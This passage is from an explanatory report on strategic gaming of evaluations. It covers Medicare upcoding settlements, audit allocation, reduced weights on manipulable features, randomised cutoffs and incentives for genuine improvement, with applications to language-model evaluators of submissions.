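Companies usually settle for less. In January 2026, affiliates of Kaiser Permanente agreed to pay $556 million, the largest settlement yet over private Medicare plans' risk scores (Bass, Berry & Sims, *Kaiser Permanente Affiliates Settle Medicare Risk Adjustment Fraud Case for $556 Million*). The government alleged that Kaiser had added about 500,000 diagnoses worth roughly $1 billion (Becker's ASC Review, *Kaiser's $556M Medicare Advantage whistleblower lawsuit*). If the allegations were right, Kaiser gained more from the diagnoses than it repaid.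 Kaiser described the case as a dispute over documentation rules and said it had settled to avoid a long court battle.

In August 2026 The Villages Health, a group of clinics serving a large retirement community in Florida, agreed to a $541.5 million settlement. Central Florida Public Media's *The Villages Health's $541 million settlement highlights the cost of 'upcoding'* (2026) reports that the group allegedly gained $361 million, so the settlement is 1.5 times its gain. If being caught means paying 1.5 times the gain, the chance of being caught would have to reach two in three to deter a false code. The real ratio is probably lower, because the insurers that passed on the diagnoses are responsible for part of the settlement and may have gained too. RISE's *Chart amendments and plan repayment sit at the center* notes that the agreement settles allegations and does not establish liability.

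The settlement describes clinic staff adding diagnoses to patients' files months later, sometimes with monitoring, evaluations or treatments to support them. An auditor who compared the bill with the altered chart might have found no discrepancy. The Villages Health reported the problem itself and received credit for doing so. In the Kaiser case, former employees came forward and will share about $95 million. People who saw the records being changed can expose false entries that look valid in the chart.

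Whistleblower lawsuits can also expose a whole scheme at once. An auditor is very unlikely to pick any one of 500,000 diagnoses, but a single whistleblower can put all of them at risk. Lawsuits may therefore deter organised upcoding better than the audit rate suggests. In support of this, hospitals' use of the highest-paying lung diagnosis fell after lawsuits in the 1990s. The threat is weaker when the penalty arrives late. Kaiser settled in 2026 over conduct that the government dated to between 2009 and 2018, according to Bloomberg Law's *Kaiser Affiliates Agree to $556 Million False Claims Settlement* (2026).

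A large settlement is also weak evidence that an insurer codes more heavily than others. Kaiser's risk scores were below the industry average in the study of 2021 revenue, and an insurer with much higher scores could owe nothing if its charts supported every code.

### Choosing whom to audit

*Incentivizing Truthfulness Through Audits in Strategic Classification* (Estornell, Das and Vorobeychik, 2021) models an agency that allocates something valuable, such as housing for homeless people, using a score based partly on what applicants say about themselves. The agency can audit only some applicants. If everyone above a cutoff receives help, its best policy is to audit at random among all the applicants who could have gained by lying, with the same probability for each. Checking anyone else wastes an audit, and checking some of these applicants less often would make lying safer for them.

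Working out who could have gained from a lie can be computationally hard. It is harder still when the agency has a fixed number of places to give out, because each applicant's result then depends on what everyone else reports. Estornell and colleagues also proved that there is no efficient general method, even an approximate one, for telling whether audits can make everyone truthful, though they found special cases in which it is possible.

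Medicare's diagnoses have different prices, so equal audit rates would not deter false codes equally. Rearranging the deterrence condition gives the audit rate each code needs:

p ≥ g/(g + F)

MedPAC estimates that each of the 20 most common conditions is worth roughly $1,000 to $5,500 a year. If each false code caught led to repayment plus a hypothetical $20,000 penalty, auditors would need to catch about 5% of false codes at the bottom of that range and 22% at the top to make false coding unprofitable on average.

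Auditing the tenth of members with the most suspicious scores recovers more money per audit but leaves the other nine-tenths unchecked. Medicare published its methods for the 2018 and 2019 audits years after insurers had submitted the diagnoses, so insurers could not have adjusted those submissions in response. But if they expect the same approach in later years, they can spread false codes thinly across members whose scores look ordinary. Also auditing a random sample of the remaining members would make that riskier.

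## Evaluator designs that weaken or redirect gaming

Audits and penalties make gaming riskier under an existing rule. An evaluator can also change the rule to reduce the benefit of gaming. It can give less weight to features that are easy to alter, decide close cases at random, or reward features that submitters can raise only through real improvement. Keeping the rule secret is a weaker defence because outsiders can often work it out.

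### Lower weights on features that are easy to alter

Medicare's V28 formula stopped paying for some heavily coded diagnoses. Dropping a feature throws away any true information it carried, so an evaluator may do better to keep it at a reduced weight. Frankel and Kartik (2019) worked out when and why to do this in *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*.

Their submitters differ in quality and also in gaming ability, which covers skill, money and willingness to game. The evaluator estimates quality by multiplying a single report by a weight. A higher weight makes gaming more rewarding, so reports move further from the truth. In a simple case,

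x = q + bg

where x is the report, q is quality, g is gaming ability and b is the weight. Quality and gaming ability are independent, and each has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. Setting the mean of g to 0 loses nothing, because an evaluator that knows the average amount of gaming can subtract it. The harm comes from differences in gaming between submitters, which the evaluator can't distinguish from differences in quality.

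The evaluator's estimate is bx, or bq + b²g, so its mean squared error is

(1 − b)² + b⁴

The first term is the error from giving true quality too little weight, and the second is the error from gaming.

Honest reports equal quality, so an evaluator that fits its rule to them chooses a weight of 1. Once submitters respond to that weight, the error is 1, the same as if the evaluator had ignored the reports and given everyone the average. The evaluator can then refit its rule to the new reports, for which the best weight is 1/(1 + b²), but each new weight changes the reports again.

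| Rule | Weight in use | Error after submitters respond | Best weight for the resulting reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted to honest reports | 1.00 | 1.000 | 0.50 |
| First refit | 0.50 | 0.313 | 0.80 |
| Second refit | 0.80 | 0.450 | 0.61 |
| Third refit | 0.61 | 0.291 | 0.73 |
| Where refitting settles | 0.68 | 0.318 | 0.68 |
| Best weight to commit to | 0.59 | 0.289 | 0.74 |

Refitting settles at a weight of 0.68, where the weight in use is also the best fit. Committing in advance to 0.59 instead lowers the error by about 9%. Because 0.68 is the best fit, a slightly lower weight fits only negligibly worse, but it reduces gaming and makes every report more informative. Frankel and Kartik proved that the best weight to commit to is always below any positive weight at which refitting could settle. When quality and gaming ability are independent, the best weight is at most about 21% lower,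 however easy gaming becomes.

#### Why commitment is hard to sustain

An analyst examining the reports submitted under a weight of 0.59 would find that a weight of 0.74 fitted them better. Switching to 0.74 would cut the error from 0.289 to 0.258 until submitters noticed the change, after which the error would rise to 0.370. The evaluator therefore has to keep the weight at 0.59, even though the data it has favour 0.74.

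Competition makes it harder for an evaluator to commit to giving gameable data less weight. A bank that gives credit scores less weight than the data justify will lose money to rivals that use them fully, even if all banks would judge borrowers better if they all gave the scores less weight. Frankel and Kartik therefore expect a competitive market to reach the refitted weight, and think the lower weight would require government intervention or collusion. A dominant search engine can commit more easily than one college among hundreds.

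A lower weight is also a mistake if gaming ability is part of what the evaluator is meant to predict. A student who prepares well for an admissions test may also prepare well for university exams. In the example, if gaming ability makes up more than 38% of what is being predicted, the evaluator should commit to a weight above the one that refitting reaches.

Computer scientists study the refitting loop as *performative prediction*, in which using a predictor changes the data it is meant to predict. Perdomo and colleagues, who introduced the term in 2020, call a rule *performatively stable* if it is the best fit for the data it produces, and *performatively optimal* if no other rule would have a lower error when each is measured on the data it would produce. In the example, 0.68 is stable and 0.59 is optimal. Perdomo and colleagues proved that repeated refitting reaches a stable rule if the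 data respond weakly enough to changes in the rule and the measure of error is well behaved.

When the data change a lot in response to the evaluator, refitting may never settle. If the standard deviation of gaming ability were 3 instead of 1, the evaluator would eventually alternate between weights of 0.87 and 0.13, with errors of 5.2 and 0.76. Committing to a weight of one-third would keep the error at 0.56.

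*Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2025) simulated a similar failure with three features, in which half the population could game at a tenth of the others' cost. After 1,000 rounds of refitting, the rule was still swinging between high and low weights on the feature that was easiest to alter. Every version had a squared error below 2 on the data used to fit it, but above 1,000 once people responded. A rule that accounted for gaming from the start had an error of 6.9.

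#### Publishing only a combined score

An organisation can more easily commit to reducing a feature's weight if it hides the individual features from the people who make the decision. Ian Ball analyses this arrangement in *Scoring Strategic Agents*. An intermediary, such as a credit bureau, combines several features into one score, and the decision-maker sees only that score. The decision-maker can still give the whole score more or less weight, but can't restore the weight that the intermediary took off one feature.

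Suppose the evaluator in the example also has a noisy test that nobody can game. Its result equals quality plus a random error with a variance of 1.

| Arrangement | Weight on the report | Weight on the test | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision-maker sees both and refits | 0.59 | 0.21 | 0.205 |
| Decision-maker sees only the best combined score | 0.52 | 0.29 | 0.193 |
| Evaluator commits to both weights | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.188 |

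The combined score captures about two-thirds of the benefit of full commitment by giving the report less weight, relative to the test, than the data would justify. This requires at least two features, because a decision-maker who received a score based on the report alone would scale it back up to a weight of 0.68.

### The experiment in Kenya

An evaluator can't reduce the right weights unless it knows how easily submitters can alter each feature. Björkegren and his co-authors measured this in a field experiment with 1,557 smartphone owners in Nairobi. They built an app like those of Kenyan lenders, which base loan decisions partly on how people use their phones. People already game these lenders. According to a news report the researchers cite, one fraudster used 30 SIM cards to work out a lender's formula and took $30,000 in a day.

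The app first recorded how people used their phones when nothing depended on it. The researchers then offered randomly chosen weekly payments for changing a single behaviour, such as 3 shillings for each text sent. They used how much people changed the behaviour to measure how hard it was to manipulate.

In an earlier version of the paper, *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (2020), raising the payment by one US cent per text led people to send about 25 more texts a week. An extra cent for each person they called during working hours raised the number of people they called in those hours by only 0.5. Someone at the 90th percentile of gaming ability found gaming 2.5 times as easy as someone at the 10th.

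Next, the researchers built two kinds of rule that predicted a person's income, intelligence or overall phone activity from phone use. The standard kind used LASSO, a common statistical method that keeps only the most useful features, and assumed behaviour would stay the same. The robust kind chose the weights that would predict best after people had responded to the rule.

The standard income rule added 0.63 cents to a person's payment for each call made and deducted 0.40 cents for each text sent. The robust rule kept most of the reward for calls, at 0.54 cents, but cut the deduction for sent texts to 0.11 cents. It also deducted 0.12 cents for each text sent or received in the evening.

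Finally, the researchers randomly assigned people to a rule and offered them up to 1,000 shillings, about $10, if the app guessed that they were, for example, high earners. Only some people saw the formula. The 2020 version gives the typical error in dollars for the three kinds of prediction combined.

| | Standard rule | Robust rule |
|---|---|---|
| Formula hidden | $4.00 | $3.80 |
| Formula shown | $4.93 | $4.31 |

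When the formula was disclosed, the robust rule's error was 13% lower than the standard rule's. In the 2025 version of their paper, Björkegren and colleagues estimate that disclosure reduced accuracy by 23% for the standard rule and 9.3% for the robust one, with standard errors of 5.9 and 4.2 percentage points.

This is good evidence that a rule can be designed to account for real people's gaming, but the rules predicted income poorly even before anyone gamed them. Phone use explained only about 2% of the variation in income, and the typical error was larger than the average weekly payment of about $3. When the formula was shown, the comparison of income rules alone had fewer than 100 weekly observations per rule, and the difference was only $0.21.

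People who did not see the formula seemed to guess it badly. When asked to use their phones like high earners, they made fewer calls and sent more texts on average, the opposite of what the rule rewarded, though these estimates were too noisy to be conclusive. They had only a short time to learn and no advisers.

Paying people to game a rule can show how hard each behaviour is to manipulate, but it is expensive. The 2026 online appendix to *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* tests the cheaper method of asking people how they would respond to hypothetical payments. Their answers implied that sending extra texts was about 100 times as hard as the paid experiment had found. Even so, the model predicts that an income rule based on the survey would have an error of $3.64 when the formula is public, compared with $3.88 for the standard rule and $3.59 for a rule based on the experiment. The survey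 brought no improvement to the intelligence rule.

#### Weights inside a language model

The operator of a language-model evaluator has no list of feature weights to edit, so it would first have to estimate how much each feature affects the score. It could take real submissions, change one feature at a time, such as length or similarity to the job advertisement, and score each version repeatedly. Pagan and colleagues' findings on cover letters suggest which features to try.

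The operator would also need to know how hard each feature is to manipulate. Following the Kenyan design, it could pay randomly chosen test applicants to raise their scores and record which features they changed. These applicants should have the writing tools that real ones use, because a language model may take only seconds to change a feature that is hard to change by hand. The operator should also record how much the score increases vary between applicants, since it can subtract inflation that is the same for everyone. To decide how much weight to give each feature, it would need an independent measure of quality, such as later job performance.

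The operator then has to lower a weight by trial and error. Telling the model to ignore a feature may only partly work. GPT-4o, for example, still strongly preferred its own CV summaries after Xu and colleagues told it to disregard who had written them. The operator could instead have another program rewrite every submission in the same plain style, or subtract a feature's estimated effect from the final score. After either change, the operator would have to measure the weights again, because removing differences in length, for example, may lead the model to give more weight to another feature that is just as easy to alter.

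### Letting chance decide close cases

A sharp cutoff can make a tiny change in a report very valuable, as it did with the reported weights of German babies just above 1,500 grams. *The Role of Randomness and Noise in Strategic Classification*, by Mark Braverman and Sumegha Garg, studies rules that give borderline submitters a probability of acceptance instead of a yes or no.

In the earlier worked example, quality is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and submitters at 0.6 or above deserve acceptance. Raising a report costs 5 per unit, and acceptance is worth 1. Suppose the evaluator rejects everyone below 0.5, accepts everyone above 0.7, and raises the chance of acceptance steadily from 0% to 100% in between. Raising a report by 0.01 then costs 0.05 and adds at most 5 percentage points to the chance of acceptance, a gain worth at most 0.05. Nobody gains by gaming, so the evaluator can expect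 honest reports.

This rule misjudges 5% of submitters, split equally between undeserving people it accepts and deserving people it rejects. A fixed cutoff of 0.8 misjudges nobody, but deserving submitters have to game to meet it, which creates a loss of 0.10 when averaged over all submitters. If each mistake counts as a loss equal to the value of acceptance, the total loss is 0.05 with the gradual rule and 0.10 with the cutoff.

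Braverman and Garg's general result has the same condition. They proved that the most efficient rules must be randomised, where efficiency means accuracy minus what deserving submitters spend on gaming. In many natural cases, the best such rule gives nobody a reason to change a report. If only accuracy counted, the 0.8 cutoff would be the better choice here.

Randomness can also improve accuracy when the cost of gaming is low and reports have a maximum. In the worked example, at a gaming cost of 1.25 per unit, an evaluator using the best fixed cutoff misjudges 40% of submitters. If the chance of acceptance instead rises steadily from 0% at a report of 0.2 to 100% at a report of 1, the evaluator misjudges only 20%. But the lower the gaming cost, the more gradual the rise has to be. At a cost of 0.25, even a perfect report has only a 20% chance of acceptance, and the evaluator misjudges 36%,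 little better than if it rejected everyone.

#### Instability and unfairness

A randomised rule is as hard to sustain as a reduced weight. Once everyone reports honestly, the evaluator could drop the lottery for one round, accept exactly those at 0.6 or above and make no mistakes. If submitters expect this, they will start gaming again.

Braverman and Garg observe that it is hard to hold institutions to a randomised rule, especially when several compete. They suggest making the information itself noisier, because an evaluator can't remove noise that is already in the data it receives. For example, a school district might give every college a student's grade band instead of her exact mark, or use a shorter exam. In some of their cases, a noisier signal made decisions more accurate and fairer between groups with different gaming costs.

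The main objection to randomised decisions is that chance decides individual cases. Under the gradual rule from 0.5 to 0.7, a deserving submitter at 0.65 has a one in four chance of rejection, and the evaluator can't give her a reason that distinguishes her from someone with the same report who got in. Björkegren and colleagues use fixed rules because randomness undermines a major aim of transparency, "that people know how they are evaluated". Human review already involves a lot of luck, as the two NeurIPS committees showed, so an announced lottery might only make the luck visible and the odds equal. That defence works for close cases but not for near-certain ones.

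Repeated attempts also weaken the design. An undeserving submitter at 0.55 has a 25% chance of acceptance, but if she applies to five evaluators that draw independently, her chance of at least one acceptance is 76%. A single evaluator can prevent this by keeping the first draw for each person, but separate employers or journals would have to share records to do the same.

Language-model scores already vary from run to run, so the operator would need to measure how much a typical edit still raises the chance of acceptance. It could score the original and edited versions many times and compare the gain with the cost of the edit. If acceptance is worth $1,000 to an author (an invented figure), a $0.25 rewrite pays for itself if it raises the chance of acceptance by at least 0.025 percentage points. Adding enough noise to keep the gain below that threshold would make the decision close to a pure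 lottery.

### Rewarding improvement

Lower weights and randomness reduce the reward for honest effort as well as for gaming. If submitters can improve, it may be better to design the evaluator so that improving is their best option.

Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan model this choice in *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?* A submitter divides limited effort among activities, some of which the evaluator wants to encourage. The evaluator sees only the features these activities produce. In a version of their classroom example with invented figures, a student can study, cheat on the test or copy homework.

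| One hour spent on | Test points | Homework points |
|---|---|---|
| Studying | 3 | 3 |
| Cheating on the test | 5 | 0 |
| Copying homework | 0 | 5 |

If the grade depends only on the test, the student cheats, because an hour of cheating earns 5 points and an hour of studying earns 3. If the test and homework count equally, an hour of studying earns 3 points on each, for a total of 6, while an hour of cheating on either one earns 5. Studying remains the best choice as long as neither counts more than 1.5 times as much as the other. If the test counts double, an hour of cheating on it earns 10 points and an hour of studying earns 9.

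The teacher can find weights that encourage studying because faking its results takes longer than doing it. Earning 3 test points by cheating and 3 homework points by copying would take the student 0.6 hours each, or 1.2 hours in total. If cheating and copying each earned 7 points an hour, faking both results would take 0.86 hours, and no weights would make studying worthwhile. The teacher would then have to make cheating harder or add a measure that responds only to studying, such as an oral exam.

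Kleinberg and Raghavan proved that if any rule that never lowers a score when a feature increases can produce a given division of effort, a weighted sum of the features can too, so more complicated rules are unnecessary. The weights may differ from those that best predict quality, so designing an evaluator to encourage improvement may make it less accurate.

#### What causes quality

The teacher in the example knows that studying produces knowledge, but evaluators often know only that a feature is correlated with quality. In *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise* (2020), John Miller, Smitha Milli and Moritz Hardt argue that an evaluator can't reliably encourage improvement without learning which features cause quality.

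Suppose that 80% of programmers with a certain certificate do well in a job, compared with 50% of those without it. The certificate course might teach useful skills, or good programmers might be more likely to take it. An employer's records would look the same in both cases. If the employer starts rewarding the certificate, more applicants will take the course. If the course teaches useful skills, their chance of doing well rises to 80%. If it doesn't, their chance stays at 50%, and the employer has encouraged gaming even though every certificate is genuine.

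Miller and his co-authors proved this point. Any method that could always find a rule encouraging improvement would also reveal which features cause quality, so designing the rule is at least as hard as working out causes. Past records alone are generally not enough to do that. The employer could pay for randomly chosen applicants to take the course and see whether they do better. Otherwise, it would have to rely on what it already knows about how people learn to program.

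Shrivastava and colleagues avoid the problem by assuming that newly acquired features are as good a sign of quality as original ones. Under that assumption, they show that an evaluator that can't predict improvement precisely does better with the stricter cutoff designed for gaming than with the cutoff designed for honest reports. Suppose a submitter's chance of deserving acceptance equals her report, reports are spread evenly from 0 to 1, and she can improve enough to raise hers by up to 0.2. With the honest-report cutoff of 0.5, everyone between 0.3 and 0.5 improves to exactly 0.5, where half deserve acceptance, and the evaluator misjudges 27% of all submitters. With the stricter cutoff of 0.7, it misjudges 23%, because the people who improve to meet it have a 70% chance of deserving acceptance.

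*Conservative classifiers do consistently well with improving agents* (Sharma and Sun, 2025) also recommends caution, in a setting where submitters make only real changes and never game. When an evaluator is unsure whether a certain kind of submission is good enough, wrongly rejecting it is the safer mistake, because a deserving submitter may still be able to get in by producing something clearly better. Wrongly accepting it lets undeserving submitters settle for that kind, and more may do so as word spreads. However, the paper's measure of error does not count the extra work that a strict rule demands of people who already deserved acceptance.

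#### Submitters who can both game and improve

Most real submitters can change both the features they report and their true quality. *Anticipating Gaming to Incentivize Improvement* (2025) models an evaluator that announces a cutoff and submitters who each choose among actions that may change their reported features, their true quality or both. The actions differ in the resources they require and in how well they work.

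Suppose gaming raises a submitter's reported score by up to 0.1 and costs 0.2, while improvement raises both the score and the submitter's true quality by up to 0.3 and costs 0.5. Acceptance is worth 1, and submitters with a quality of 0.6 or above deserve it. If the cutoff is 0.6, submitters between 0.5 and 0.6 choose gaming because it costs less, and they are accepted without deserving it. Submitters between 0.3 and 0.5 can't reach the cutoff by gaming, so they improve.

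If the evaluator raises the cutoff to 0.7, nobody below 0.6 can reach it by gaming. People between 0.4 and 0.6 improve, and everyone who gets in deserves to. But deserving people between 0.6 and 0.7 now have to game to get in, and those between 0.3 and 0.4, who would have improved to reach 0.6, give up. The design works only because gaming can't raise a report as much as improvement can. If gaming could also raise a report by 0.3, everyone would game, and no cutoff would lead anyone to improve.

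An evaluator could encourage people far below the cutoff by adding an easier target. *Shaping Human-AI Interactions to Provide Improvement Pathways and Balance Competing Objectives* (Naggita, 2026) develops methods for setting reachable targets and for classifying people who both game and improve. In the example, a smaller reward for reaching 0.4 could give people between 0.1 and 0.3 a reason to improve, as long as it was worth more than the 0.5 cost of improving. But people between 0.3 and 0.4 could reach the same target by gaming, so each new target creates a new group for whom gaming is the lowest-cost option.

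#### Comparing real work with rewriting

To encourage improvement, the operator of a language-model evaluator would have to measure how much the same effort adds to a score when spent on real work and when spent on gaming. A conference could randomly assign volunteer authors to spend either a week on new experiments or an afternoon rewriting their papers for the model. It could then score all the papers with the model and have experts judge them without knowing who had done what. The experts' judgements would show whether each approach had made the papers better.

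Baumann and colleagues measured only one side of this comparison, the gain from rewriting. If a week of experiments added no more to the score than a $0.25 rewrite, an author who cared only about the score would not run them. The operator would then need to find and reward features that real work improves and rewriting does not, such as whether the paper's code reproduces its results when the evaluator runs it. Authors might still choose easy questions because the answers were simple to reproduce, so the experts would also need to judge whether the papers' questions were worth asking.
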